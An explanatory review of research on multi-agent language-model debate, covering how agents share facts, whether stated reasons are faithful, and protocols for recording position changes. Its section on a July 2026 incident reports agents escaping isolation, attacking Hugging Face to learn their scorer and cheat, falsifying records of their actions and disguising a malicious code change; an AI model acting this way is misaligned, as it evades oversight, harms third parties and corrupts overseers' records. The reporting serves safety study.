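Across 15 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best after discussion, at 67.1%, while discussion did not improve GPT-5-Nano's accuracy.

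Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to 96 people in groups of four, who had 15 minutes to chat and earned money for correct answers:

| Groups | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion raised accuracy by a similar amount for people and GPT-4.1, so this failure is not unique to language models. But people reached almost two-thirds of the accuracy they had with all the facts, while GPT-4.1 reached about a third of its own. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the agents were instructed to keep each message to one or two sentences, which may have discouraged them from sharing facts that did not seem important.

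Li and colleagues tested whether agents fail to share facts or fail to use them by making every agent disclose all its information in the first round. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% with GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. Only telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information was much less effective, with accuracy of 46.7% on the three tasks that people also did.

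A short procedure worked better. Each agent had to contribute one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarise the evidence before voting. With GPT-4.1, this raised accuracy on the 18 tasks from 3.7% to 80.0%, although the agents still did not know that their information differed.

These rates don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary work. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those in which agents with partial information were nearly always wrong before discussion. The problem arises only when agents have different information, as they commonly do when one reads a company's server logs and another reads its customer complaints. If three essay markers all have the complete essay, any of them can find the footnote, but if only one receives the page it is on, the others depend on that marker to mention it.

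### Does evidence fade from round to round?

Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, makes a more general claim: as agents rework one another's messages, their reasoning loses touch with the evidence, even if their answers stay accurate. The argument rests on a theorem of information theory. Let *E* be the evidence and *O*ₜ everything the agents write in round *t*. The mutual information *I*(*E*; *O*ₜ) measures how much a reader could learn about the evidence from those texts. If the agents write the next round using nothing but the previous one, then

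*I*(*E*; *O*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*E*; *O*ₜ).

Reworking a message cannot add information about its source. If every marker's first message leaves out the rainfall figure, and the markers see only those messages in later rounds, nobody can recover it.

The inequality holds under Shin's conditions, but many debates don't meet them. One condition is that agents see the evidence only at the start. In Wang and Yang's debates, the full question stays in the prompt for the second round, and Batra and colleagues' program resends it every time. An agent that overlooked a symptom can therefore go back and notice it. Shin accepts that the theorem doesn't cover such debates, so it cannot explain why Wang and Yang's agents covered fewer of the experts' points.

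The theorem also puts an upper limit on information but doesn't prove that any is lost. Merging two differently worded statements of the same fact discards words but no evidence, so Shin's argument that loss is certain whenever the step that combines agents' texts discards something is too strong. Having less information isn't always worse either, since a good summary leaves out details that don't matter.

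Shin tested the claim on 300 scientific statements that agents had to check against supplied evidence. A program split each response into separate claims and scored it, giving credit only for claims the evidence supported. In one form of debate, this score was 43% lower than without debate, while accuracy was 12% lower.

When the debate ended in a majority vote, the score fell to 1.7% of its level without debate. A bare vote contains almost no claims to check, so this drop follows from the scoring method. In Shin's proposed remedy, an agent consults the evidence again in every round. This brought the score back to 98% of the level without debate, so debating still did not improve it.

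It's also uncertain how well the score reflects what people mean by grounded reasoning. When Shin had people rate the faithfulness of responses, their agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of at most 0.018). Shin concludes that human ratings are too unstable to serve as a standard. That leaves the score without a human check, so a drop of 43% is hard to interpret.

### When different reasons strengthen an answer

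Different reasons for the same answer can be better than identical ones. Two doctors may recommend the same operation, one because of a scan and the other because of a blood test. If both findings are real, the case for operating is stronger than if both doctors had cited the scan. Wang and Yang, however, treat low similarity between reasons as a warning sign, and they class "complementary reasoning", meaning different reasons that do not conflict, as a severe failure. It was the largest group among their lowest-scoring correct answers, with 18 of 50 cases on MedThink-Bench and 23 of 50 on MedQA.

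A calculation with the essay shows how much depends on the way the reasons relate. Suppose two markers give a 3, and each points to a figure that has no source. One missing source is enough for a 3. If each marker's observation is right 80% of the time, independently of the other's, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%.

If the second marker only copied the first one's observation, the chance stays at 80%.

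Now suppose the observations conflict. The first marker writes that only the rainfall figure lacks a source, and the second that only the price figure does. They cannot both be right. Ruling out that possibility leaves a 0.32 chance that exactly one is right and a 0.04 chance that neither is, so the chance that at least one is right becomes

0.32 / (0.32 + 0.04) = 89%.

The mark of 3 is still fairly likely to be right, but each marker's observation now has only a 44% chance of being right. A teacher could reasonably keep the mark and still not know what to tell the pupil. The conflict may also be a sign that the markers are less careful than the assumed 80%, which would lower all these figures.

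The calculation for separate reasons assumes that the markers make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model even when their reasons differ.

Each reason also has to support the answer. In the atropine example, one agent said the drug inhibits the enzyme, which would be a reason not to give it, so that agent's explanation doesn't support the answer.

Whether a reason caused the agent's answer matters less if a reader can check the reason. But a marking agent that has already settled on a 3 may report only the faults and leave out a footnote that would support a 4, so the teacher also needs to check for evidence that supports a higher mark.

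Timing is the easiest condition to check. If the markers gave different, compatible reasons before they read each other's messages, neither can have copied the other. After several rounds, a marker may have reworded a peer's reason or dropped one of its own under pressure to agree. A system that keeps only the final messages discards the first responses, which are the best record of what each agent found on its own.

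## What do people understand and believe when they read agents' reasons?

A full record of a discussion is useful only if people can understand it. A researcher could test their understanding by showing them an agent's reversal, asking why it happened and comparing their answers with what rerunning the discussion shows about the cause. Recent studies with human participants have examined how students felt about the agents they talked to, what builders want from a transcript and how far written arguments shift opinions, but none had participants explain why an agent had changed its position.

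### Students who wanted to know why

Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics Training Agents*, had 45 science and engineering undergraduates discuss the ethics of a fictional product, a smart lens with a tiny camera that extends the wearer's memory. Each of the 15 groups had three students and three agents, with a fourth agent as facilitator, all running on GPT-4o. The three agents played students. One cared most about people who might be left out, another about duties and worst cases, and the third about what was practical. The undergraduates knew that these three participants were AI.

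Afterwards, the students rated one another higher than every agent on contribution, diversity of perspectives and influence. In group interviews, they complained that the agents agreed with nearly everything. Regardless of their assigned outlook, the agents objected only to extreme statements, such as a claim that engineers do not have to care about ethics, so a reader learns little from their agreement.

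The students also said that the agents gave ideas without showing how they thought. One complained, "We only talk about the opinions, but not the reasoning behind them". They wanted to know why an agent had come up with an idea and why it considered it important. Another student said that without this explanation, people just thought "oh, okay" and moved on. A third asked for a screen that would gather each agent's messages in one place. This would also help with reversals by putting an agent's old and new positions next to each other.

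Much of this problem came from the system's design. Pilot testers had found long messages tiring, so the researchers limited each one to 150 characters. The facilitator also allowed only one answer per question, and the students asked only 74 questions, about five per group. The study therefore can't show whether GPT-4o would have given better reasons with more space. It does show a conflict in what readers want, since the pilot testers disliked long messages but later participants missed the reasoning that longer messages could have contained.

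The students put 59 of their 74 questions to agents. If they had chosen at random among the other five participants, about 44 (60%) would have gone to agents. They said that questioning a person felt confrontational. One student asked an agent about an opinion that a person had also expressed, and got only "about 80%" of the answer they wanted. People may therefore use an agent's reply in place of a person's reasons even when the two don't match.

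Students also judged the same mistake differently depending on who made it. One participant trusted the agent playing a social welfare student less after it suggested putting an LED in a contact lens, but said the same suggestion from a human welfare student would have been understandable. Others expected the agents to cite sources, as chatbots often do, but did not expect this of people.

The students' ratings of their own ethical awareness and reasoning rose substantially after the session (effect sizes of 1.43 and 1.28, where 0.8 is conventionally large). The study had no control group, so some of the gain may come from novelty or from discussing ethics in any form. The ratings also do not measure whether the students understood the agents. Seo and colleagues recommend that agents show more of their reasoning, but warn that readers may mistake fluent reasoning for expertise.

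### What builders want to see

People who build multi-agent systems can see more of the agents' exchanges than the students could, but they disagree about what to show. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 early adopters at one large technology organisation. All had built a working multi-agent tool or a prototype and used it in their daily work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer, and five had other roles, such as product manager or designer.

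For some participants, transparency meant that a developer could see what an agent was working on and what information it had at each moment. Others wanted users to know what a system could not do, or wanted auditors to be able to trace how it had reached an answer. One participant thought it was too early to offer ordinary users this kind of visibility.

These aims can conflict. One participant complained that agents "talk a lot" and produce too much information to follow, and wanted a way to jump to particular points in the conversation. A developer looking for where a marker changed its mark needs those messages. A teacher may prefer a single sentence such as "The markers agreed on a 3", but that sentence is easy to read because it leaves out the reversal. Naik and colleagues also warn that a simplified view for users may hide what an auditor needs.

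The "catch-22" in the title comes from a participant who considered transparency essential for long-term trust. According to this participant, organisations deciding whether to adopt a system care more about proof that it works, and begin to demand transparency once they rely on it. Another participant said that developers usually start to think about transparency "when things don't go as expected", and wanted a log of what information the agents had fetched, which tools they had picked and how they had interacted.

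By then it may be too late to get some of the answers. A log can preserve what the agents wrote, but not a reason an agent never gave or a chain of thought the system has discarded. Naik and colleagues make the related point that transparency added after a failure may amount to little more than damage control or after-the-fact justification.

In the interviews, 13 people at one organisation said what they thought would help. The interviews did not test whether people can understand a change of position from a log, a diagram or a summary, and the evidence for the catch-22 comes mainly from one participant's account.

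### How far a written reason shifts opinion

A reader may also believe a reason too easily. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured this with 100 multiple-choice questions that need only common sense, half about social situations and half about general knowledge. For each question, they had GPT-4o write one short argument for and one against each of two answers, the right one and a wrong one.

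People recruited online then rated how plausible an answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). They saw it with the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each answer in each condition, which gave 3,000 ratings. The table shows how the averages differed from ratings of the same answers without any argument:

| Argument shown | Right answer, social | Wrong answer, social | Right answer, general | Wrong answer, general |
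|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26 | +0.47 | −0.44 | +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39 | −0.49 | −1.08 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | +0.05 | −0.65 | −0.17 |

Arguments against right answers had the largest effect, lowering their ratings by more than a point. Arguments for wrong answers raised their ratings by almost half a point. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so some of these changes may reflect differences between the two groups of raters. Comparing only the new ratings avoids this problem. People rated the same answers 0.6 to 1.1 points higher when they read the argument for an answer than when they read the one against it.

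Surprisingly, right answers got lower ratings when readers saw arguments for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that when a text argues that something obvious is "plausible", readers infer that it is only plausible. The change of raters could also explain part of the drop.

People found it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones when each answer came with a supporting argument. Without arguments, right answers scored 1.76 points higher than wrong ones on the social questions and 1.94 points higher on the general ones. With supporting arguments, the gaps shrank to 1.03 and 1.05. When people saw both sides, right answers still scored about 0.7 points lower than they had without arguments, while scores for wrong answers changed little.

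Readers are sometimes right to be persuaded. One question is where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer is the bedroom. The argument against it is that people often share bedrooms, which is a fair reason to lower the rating a little. The arguments contain no new evidence about the person in the question, but they can remind a reader of a possibility.

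The bedroom example also shows why a convincing reason need not be faithful. GPT-4o called the bedroom a private space in one argument and a shared one in the other because the researchers had asked for both, so it was not reporting how it had reached an answer of its own. The researchers had also picked GPT-4o from four models because, in a small test, people preferred its arguments and found them the most believable. People's ratings therefore measure how well it can argue for an assigned conclusion. If a marker can argue equally convincingly for a 3 and for a 4, a teacher cannot tell from the quality of the argument for the 3 why the marker chose it.

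A model judge would be a poor substitute for human readers in this kind of test. Palta and colleagues gave the same material to 17 language models. Arguments for wrong answers raised the models' ratings by 0.8 to 1.0 points on average, about twice as much as they raised people's.

### Do reasons help people catch mistakes?

The raters judged plausibility without having to accept or reject anyone's answer, and a mistake had no consequences for them. To rely on agents sensibly, a person has to accept their right decisions and reject their wrong ones.

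Naik and colleagues describe earlier research on explanations as inconsistent, especially when users know little about the subject, and note that flawed explanations can make people rely too much on a system. Fok and Weld (2024), whom Palta and colleagues cite, conclude in their subtitle that explanations "rarely enable complementary performance" when AI advises people on decisions. In other words, the person and the system together rarely do better than either would alone.

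Researchers can test whether people understand a system by asking them to predict what it will do, answer what-if questions or find errors, and these tests would also work for reversals. In the essay case, a teacher could read the first mark, the other markers' comments, the new mark and the stated reason, then predict what the marker would have done if the rainfall figure had come with a source. To check the prediction, the researcher would add a source and rerun the marker several times. If teachers who had read the reason predicted better than teachers who had seen only the marks, the reason would have helped them understand how the marker behaves. Asking the teachers whether the new mark was right would separately measure whether the reason helped them catch errors.

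### Reading 70,000 messages after an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on computer-security tasks, and each agent was supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident was too large for any one reader to handle. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done and why. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

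The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to other agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents sorted the messages, searched the transcripts and picked out a few passages for people to inspect. They wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators often found hard to understand too.

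Even individual messages were hard for people to read. In an early one, an agent that had decided its task was impossible asked for help by stringing together labels and the words "no consumer" and "seek idea". Other agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately. METR suggests that they shared the necessary context because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

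To study motives, the investigators had analysis agents label the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored their tasks, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
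| Exploring whatever opportunities came up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping their peers | 21 |

METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat, rather than to steal answers. The counts of 97 and 89 hardly separate these motives. An analysis agent that picked one main motive for each agent labelled about 60% as wanting to understand the scorer and about 30% as wanting solutions or other agents' records. The investigators say these two motives were often hard to distinguish, and they did not check the labels in detail. Many agents already believed their tasks had no proper solution, which gives METR's conclusion some further support.

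A separate search for agents that had considered alerting a person to the misconduct returned 10 cases, but only 3 to 6 were genuine, so such results need checking.

Some of the reasoning was easy to follow. One agent acknowledged that the attack went beyond its task, then noted that the task was impossible and that there were "peers doing it", and decided to continue. The agent was openly saying that it deferred to its peers, at least in part.

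The investigators also found a reversal that came with reasons. An agent had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, but then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. In its chain of thought, the first agent weighed its reluctance against fairness and the benefit to the group, and decided to go ahead. A reader can see how it got from delaying to agreeing. But the investigators had pieced together the other agent's message from two fragments, and it is unclear from their notes whether the experiment took place.

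Striking examples like this one can mislead, because analysis agents chose many of them. METR warns that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents had approved the change.

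GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have noticed. They say they are less sure of their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can examine by hand. They also say they could not have covered so much material in the time without AI help.

The investigators had better evidence about how complete the records were. After tracing a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts, they estimated that their dataset included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. But in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their chains of thought, apparently because they did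 not expect the scorer to read them.

Readers of the published report are further removed from the evidence. OpenAI let the investigators quote only 30 excerpts from chains of thought verbatim, so they paraphrased others and marked the parts whose meaning was unclear to them.

The investigators would have had to rerun that agent without its peers' messages to learn whether "peers doing it" affected what it did. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not query, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

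## Does requiring agents to state reasons make their changes easier to trust?

The agent that mentioned "peers doing it" gave that reason without being required to. Developers can use the prompt, training or the software that stores agents' decisions to require a reason whenever an agent changes position. This requirement may make the changes easier to follow or the stated reasons more faithful, or it may only make the transcript tidier.

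### Claims, grounds and stances

Wang and Yang, who measured how well the reasons of agreeing agents match, also designed a prompt to improve the match. They call it the Grounded Debate Protocol. Each step of an agent's reasoning must have two labelled parts, and the debate round adds a third:

- **Claim:** a single statement that could turn out to be false.
- **Ground:** a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline that supports the claim.
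- **Stance:** "agree", "disagree" or "extend", directed at a particular claim by another agent, with a one-sentence justification. An agent that disagrees must name a ground of its own.

The prompt also tells agents not to change an answer just because others disagree. An agent may change its answer only if it finds a specific factual error in its own reasoning or a peer gives it a more compelling reason.

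In the essay case, the first marker replied "Good point" and moved from a 4 to a 3. Under the protocol, it might write this instead:

| Part | What the first marker writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The rainfall figure has no source. |
| Ground | The marking scheme requires a source for every figure before an essay can get a 4. |
| Stance | Agree with the second marker that the rainfall figure has no source, because the paragraph contains no reference. |
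| Mark | 3 |

A teacher can check this against the essay and the marking scheme. But the message never mentions the 4, because the format has no place for the old position. Wang and Yang's worked example has the same gap. Two agents choose the first treatment for a patient whose blood sugar indicates diabetes. The first agent objects to the second's choice of insulin. The second then answers metformin, which is correct, and writes that it will "reaffirm metformin over insulin". If it had previously chosen insulin, as the objection implies, it has changed its answer without saying so. A fourth part could fix this by requiring the old answer and what was wrong with it, such as "I gave a 4 because I had not checked the sources."

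The protocol also relies on agents to follow its rule about when to change. The program reads the labels only afterwards, for logging and analysis, and does not check the grounds given for a change. A marker that just followed the majority could therefore fill in every part correctly. Instructions about what should motivate an agent have failed before. When Wynn and colleagues promised agents points for right answers, harmful changes did not become significantly rarer.

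### Better matched reasons, slightly fewer right answers

The protocol needs no extra calls to the model and adds about 9% more tokens. Wang and Yang report its effect on the alignment score as the difference from ordinary debate divided by the spread of the scores:

| Questions and model | Effect on alignment | Accuracy, vote without debate | Accuracy, ordinary debate | Accuracy, protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
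| MedQA, Qwen 2.5 72B | +1.43 | 83.8% | 84.2% | 81.4% |
| MedThink-Bench, Qwen 2.5 72B | +1.62 | 41.5% | 41.5% | 39.1% |
| MedThink-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B | +1.99 | 49.0% | 47.0% | 43.0% |

These effects are very large by the usual standards, partly because alignment scores vary little between questions. With Qwen, the alignment score rose from 0.892 to 0.952 on MedQA and from 0.881 to 0.953 on MedThink-Bench.

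Accuracy was lowest under the protocol in all three comparisons. None of the differences is statistically significant, and the Llama test had only 100 questions, so the protocol may not reduce accuracy. Wang and Yang do not claim that it improves accuracy.

The protocol did make agents write down their reasons. With Qwen, the share of questions the researchers could not score fell from about 15% after ordinary debate to 0.4% with the protocol. The protocol also exposed more contradictions. Among the 50 lowest-scoring correct answers in each question set, the number with contradictory premises rose from 2 to 12 on MedQA and from 1 to 15 on MedThink-Bench.

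In one of these cases, a patient is in shock from blood loss. Two of the three agents first write that the resistance of the patient's blood vessels falls, when in fact it rises to keep blood flowing. Both correct themselves later in the same response and choose the right treatment. Wang and Yang argue that vague prose would probably have hidden the mistake. If so, the protocol made the reasoning easier to follow by exposing its inconsistency.

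Debate still removed some useful reasoning. Agents using the protocol covered 88.2% of the clinicians' reasoning steps before they read one another's responses and 85.6% afterwards. The second figure is higher than the 80.2% after ordinary debate, but no higher than the figure for agents that never debated.

### Shared words or shared reasons?

The alignment score rises when steps resemble each other, and a stance usually restates a peer's claim. An agent can therefore raise the score by repeating what its peer wrote, without changing its reasoning. Wang and Yang attribute the improvement partly to the shared vocabulary that stances require.

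The researchers argue that the format is not the main cause. On MedQA, writing claims and grounds before any debate had an effect of +0.62, while the debate round, which introduced stances, added +1.51. But agents also restate one another's claims in that round. When the researchers deleted the words "claim", "ground" and "stance" from the responses and scored them again, the effect shrank by only 6 to 10%, which shows that the labels themselves contribute little. The restated claims were still there, so deleting the stances and any claims copied from a peer would be a more relevant test.

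Other checks provide some support. The protocol's responses matched the experts' steps slightly better than those from ordinary debate, and GPT-4o rated their alignment at 4.86 out of 5, compared with 4.50 for debate. However, restating claims may also raise a model judge's ratings, and Wang and Yang do not report the human ratings separately for the two formats.

The comparison with ordinary debate has another weakness. Only the protocol repeated the request for written steps in the second round, which may account for some of the gain.

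None of these checks measures faithfulness, which Wang and Yang treat as a separate question. A researcher could test it in the essay case by removing the second marker's point about the rainfall figure from the prompt while keeping the other two marks. If the first marker still changed its mark to a 3 just as often, the reason it gave would not have been necessary for the change.

### When asking for reasons changes the decision

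Requiring reasons can also change what an agent decides. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tested this on an assistant that follows a group conversation and must decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. It should speak if, for example, the group has accepted a wrong fact. They used Qwen3-8B, which can reason before it answers or answer directly, and also trained a version to predict the right decision without reasoning. Both versions faced the same 400 moments:

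| Version of Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | Spoke when it should have been silent | Was silent when it should have spoken | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | Off | 98.9% | 2.6% | 0.096 |
| As released | On | 23.2% | 57.9% | 0.536 |
| Trained on decisions | Off | 27.6% | 7.9% | 0.620 |
| Trained on decisions | On | 62.4% | 23.7% | 0.367 |

The overall score gives equal weight to moments when the assistant should speak and moments when it should stay silent, and a perfect score is 1. Reasoning clearly helped the released model, which otherwise interrupted almost every time. But a program that never spoke would score about 0.475, so even with reasoning, the released model was not much use. The trained version did best with reasoning turned off, which leaves no reasoning for an auditor to read. The published rates imply that the assistant should have spoken in only 38 of the 400 moments,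 so the figures for missed opportunities are imprecise.

This is a problem for anyone who turns on reasoning to inspect an existing agent. Suppose a school uses an agent to mark pupils' work without giving reasons, then runs it again with reasons after a complaint. The second run may produce different marks, and its reasons might be faithful to those marks but explain nothing about the ones the pupils received.

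Mendi and Bent found that the reasoning had a modest effect on decisions. Many decisions changed when they kept only the first half of the reasoning, but more changed when they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. Without the filler comparison, they would have overestimated the effect, because any disruption pushed the model back towards interrupting.

That disruption also undermined an attempt to train for faithfulness. The researchers gave the model a 30% larger reward for a correct decision if cutting its reasoning short would have changed that decision. A model can earn this bonus by depending on the presence of a reasoning passage, whatever it contains. The training did not measurably improve faithfulness or decisions.

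### Training a model to write reasoning that others can continue

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes REMUL, a method that rewards a model when other models can continue its reasoning and reach the same answer. A "speaker" model answers a question, and a program cuts its reasoning at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. Three "listener" models each continue the reasoning from every cut without seeing the speaker's answer. The speaker's reward is the number of listener answers that match its own, up to nine, whether or not the speaker's answer is right.

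If a marker's reasoning begins "Clear argument, well organised", some listeners may give a 3 and others a 4. If it begins with the rule about sources and the fact that the rainfall figure has no source, most should give a 3.

Rewarding only agreement with listeners made answers less accurate, so REMUL adds a separate round of training on right answers that leaves the reasoning text out of the objective. The speakers were Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus. These are the average changes for Qwen on four sets of reasoning problems, calculated from the published scores:

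| What the training rewarded | Accuracy | Mentioned a hint that changed its answer | Needed its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with listeners | −3.2 points | +4.1 points | +0.054 |
| Right answers | +2.8 points | −2.3 points | −0.040 |
| Mentioning hints | −4.9 points | +12.6 points | −0.040 |
| Agreement, then right answers (REMUL) | +1.8 points | +2.5 points | +0.033 |

The last column comes from a test that forces the model to answer at several points in its reasoning. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model needs more of the reasoning to get the right answer. On Phi-4, REMUL raised hint mentions by 2.5 points and accuracy by 1.5 points on average.

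Training a model to mention hints increased mentions by far the most, but the model had learned to write the sentence that the test counts, and its answers became less dependent on its reasoning. REMUL's smaller gain is more believable because two measures that the training did not target also improved. After REMUL training, the model needed more of its reasoning to answer, and errors inserted into the reasoning affected its answers more.

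The gains are still small and vary. Qwen's accuracy did not change on a set of murder mysteries, where it also needed slightly less of its reasoning than before. On one benchmark of 120 questions, a two-point gain means two or three more right answers.

The reward measures whether listeners can follow the reasoning to the speaker's answer more directly than whether the reasoning is faithful, because a persuasive argument written after the decision would also lead them there. Sivakumaran and colleagues used three different models as listeners to reduce the risk that listeners share the speaker's habits. When they used three copies of the speaker instead, the gains in hint mentions were smaller.

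REMUL also made the reasoning more linear. Expressions such as "Wait" and "Hold on", which often signal a change of direction, fell from 4.37 to 3.70 per response on the hardest benchmark and also declined on the other three. Sivakumaran and colleagues note that backtracking can be useful but that too much makes reasoning hard to follow. A reader trying to understand a reversal may learn the most from a sentence such as "Wait, the rainfall figure has no source". REMUL has so far been tested only on single models solving problems, so it is unknown whether it would improve how agents explain changes of position to one another.

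### A record for every change

A debate transcript can be hard to search, and it may not show which message led the system to act. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose that software should not store a decision, clear a plan or update a memory until a structured record of the reasoning exists. The record has fields for the claim, the evidence, the objections, the missing information and the verdict. Nobody can edit a stored record, so corrections go into a new revision linked to the old one.

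For the essay, the first record would contain the mark of 4 and the reasons for it. To change the mark, the marking system would need a second record containing the new mark of 3, the missing source and a link to the first record. A teacher could then compare the two records, which the Grounded Debate Protocol does not guarantee. If the second record were incomplete, the system would have to leave the mark at 4.

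Chang and Chang separate the verdict in the record from the decision to act on it. In their invented example, a computer model predicts that a flood rescue plan will succeed, but its reliability scores suggest it is operating outside familiar conditions. The record marks the claim as deferred, and the mission software holds the plan until a drone has observed the area. A new revision then leads to a different route. A system with less at stake might have acted on the first record.

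Language models may still fill in the fields, so a record could contain a reason the agent made up afterwards. Chang and Chang argue that separate fields make each part easier to check. They would call a record faithful if an independent judge could reach the verdict from it alone and if removing evidence changed the verdict. Passing both tests would show that the recorded reasons support the mark, but not that they caused the marker to change it from a 4 to a 3.

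TRACE is a detailed proposal, but no experiment has yet shown that it improves decisions. The planned test would run two otherwise identical agents for several weeks, one of which could store memories only through these records.

### Letting the recorded arguments decide

Formal argumentation goes further by calculating the position from the recorded arguments. Chang and Chang include a version based on a rule that Dung published in 1995: an argument stands if every argument attacking it is defeated by one that stands. The essay produces a small graph:

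```
C: A footnote gives the source of the rainfall figure.
        |
        | attacks
        v
B: The rainfall figure has no source.
        |
        | attacks
        v
A: Every figure has a source, so the essay gets a 4.
```

| Arguments on record | Arguments that stand | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 4 |
| A and B | B | 3 |
| A, B and C | A and C | 4 |

The mark falls to 3 when an agent adds B and returns to 4 when the pupil points out the footnote, so every change has a recorded cause. Two more markers could repeat B without affecting the result, because this graph does not count how many markers make the same argument. A reader can also check whether an argument mattered by deleting it and recalculating the mark. *ARGORA* (2026), which converts discussions among several models into graphs of this kind with numerical strengths, criticises earlier systems for using graphs mainly to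 score answers instead of identifying which reasoning was necessary.

Vasileiou and colleagues would leave the decision to a separate solver and link each argument to the passage it came from. But a language model still chooses which arguments to write, and its reasons for choosing them remain hidden. If no agent notices the footnote, the solver will give a 3, with an explanation that is complete and easy to follow.

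Someone must also judge whether an objection is good enough to count. Chang and Chang give the example of an argument that schools should fund music lessons because pupils who take them do better at maths. One objection is that family income may explain both. A reply points out that some studies allow for income, but the evaluator finds those studies weak and rejects the reply. The solver cannot assess the studies, so it depends on the evaluator's judgement. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli, 2026) reports experiments in which the values assigned to the adjudicator determined the overall direction of a structured debate.

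Vasileiou and colleagues say that working prototypes exist only in constrained settings, for tasks such as checking claims against evidence. They present the broader system, in which people and agents revise arguments together, as a goal for research. It is still unclear whether correcting an argument graph would take people less time than making the decision themselves.

### Rules that also block corrections

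A rule against changing position without a good reason is meant to stop an agent from giving in to pressure, but it can also stop the agent from correcting a mistake. In Hao and colleagues' main experiment, blocking every change that met their definition of strict conformity would have prevented more corrections than errors. An intervention they tried suppressed both good and bad adoptions. The remedies in *DialDefer* made one model too sceptical in some subjects.

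The Grounded Debate Protocol also rules out some sensible deference. If two independent peers who are as reliable as a marker agree on a different mark, the marker has good reason to adopt theirs. But the protocol requires it to keep its own mark if it can find no error and they give no better ground. An exception could let an agent cite its peers' record as a ground, provided somebody can check that record.

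Agents still changed their answers under the protocol. With Qwen on MedThink-Bench, 26 questions had no majority before the debate and two had none afterwards, so agents changed answers on at least 24 questions. Wang and Yang do not report how many changes corrected errors and how many introduced them, so the cause of the lower accuracy is unclear.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates changes made under pressure from changes made in response to evidence, using a test that would suit these remedies. After a model answers, a user either insists without evidence that the answer is wrong or supplies evidence for the correct answer. The test needs both conditions because a model that never changes its answer would do perfectly under unsupported pressure but fail whenever it needed correcting. The study applies the test to four open-weight models after training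 or activation adjustments intended to reduce sycophancy.

A model could pass both parts by accepting anything that looks like evidence, because the evidence in this test always supports the right answer. This matters for any format that requires agents to state a specific reason, since an agent can state a false one. A third condition could give the first marker a precise but false reason to change, such as "the rainfall figure has no footnote" when it has one. Under a good rule, the marker would check the page and keep its mark of 4.
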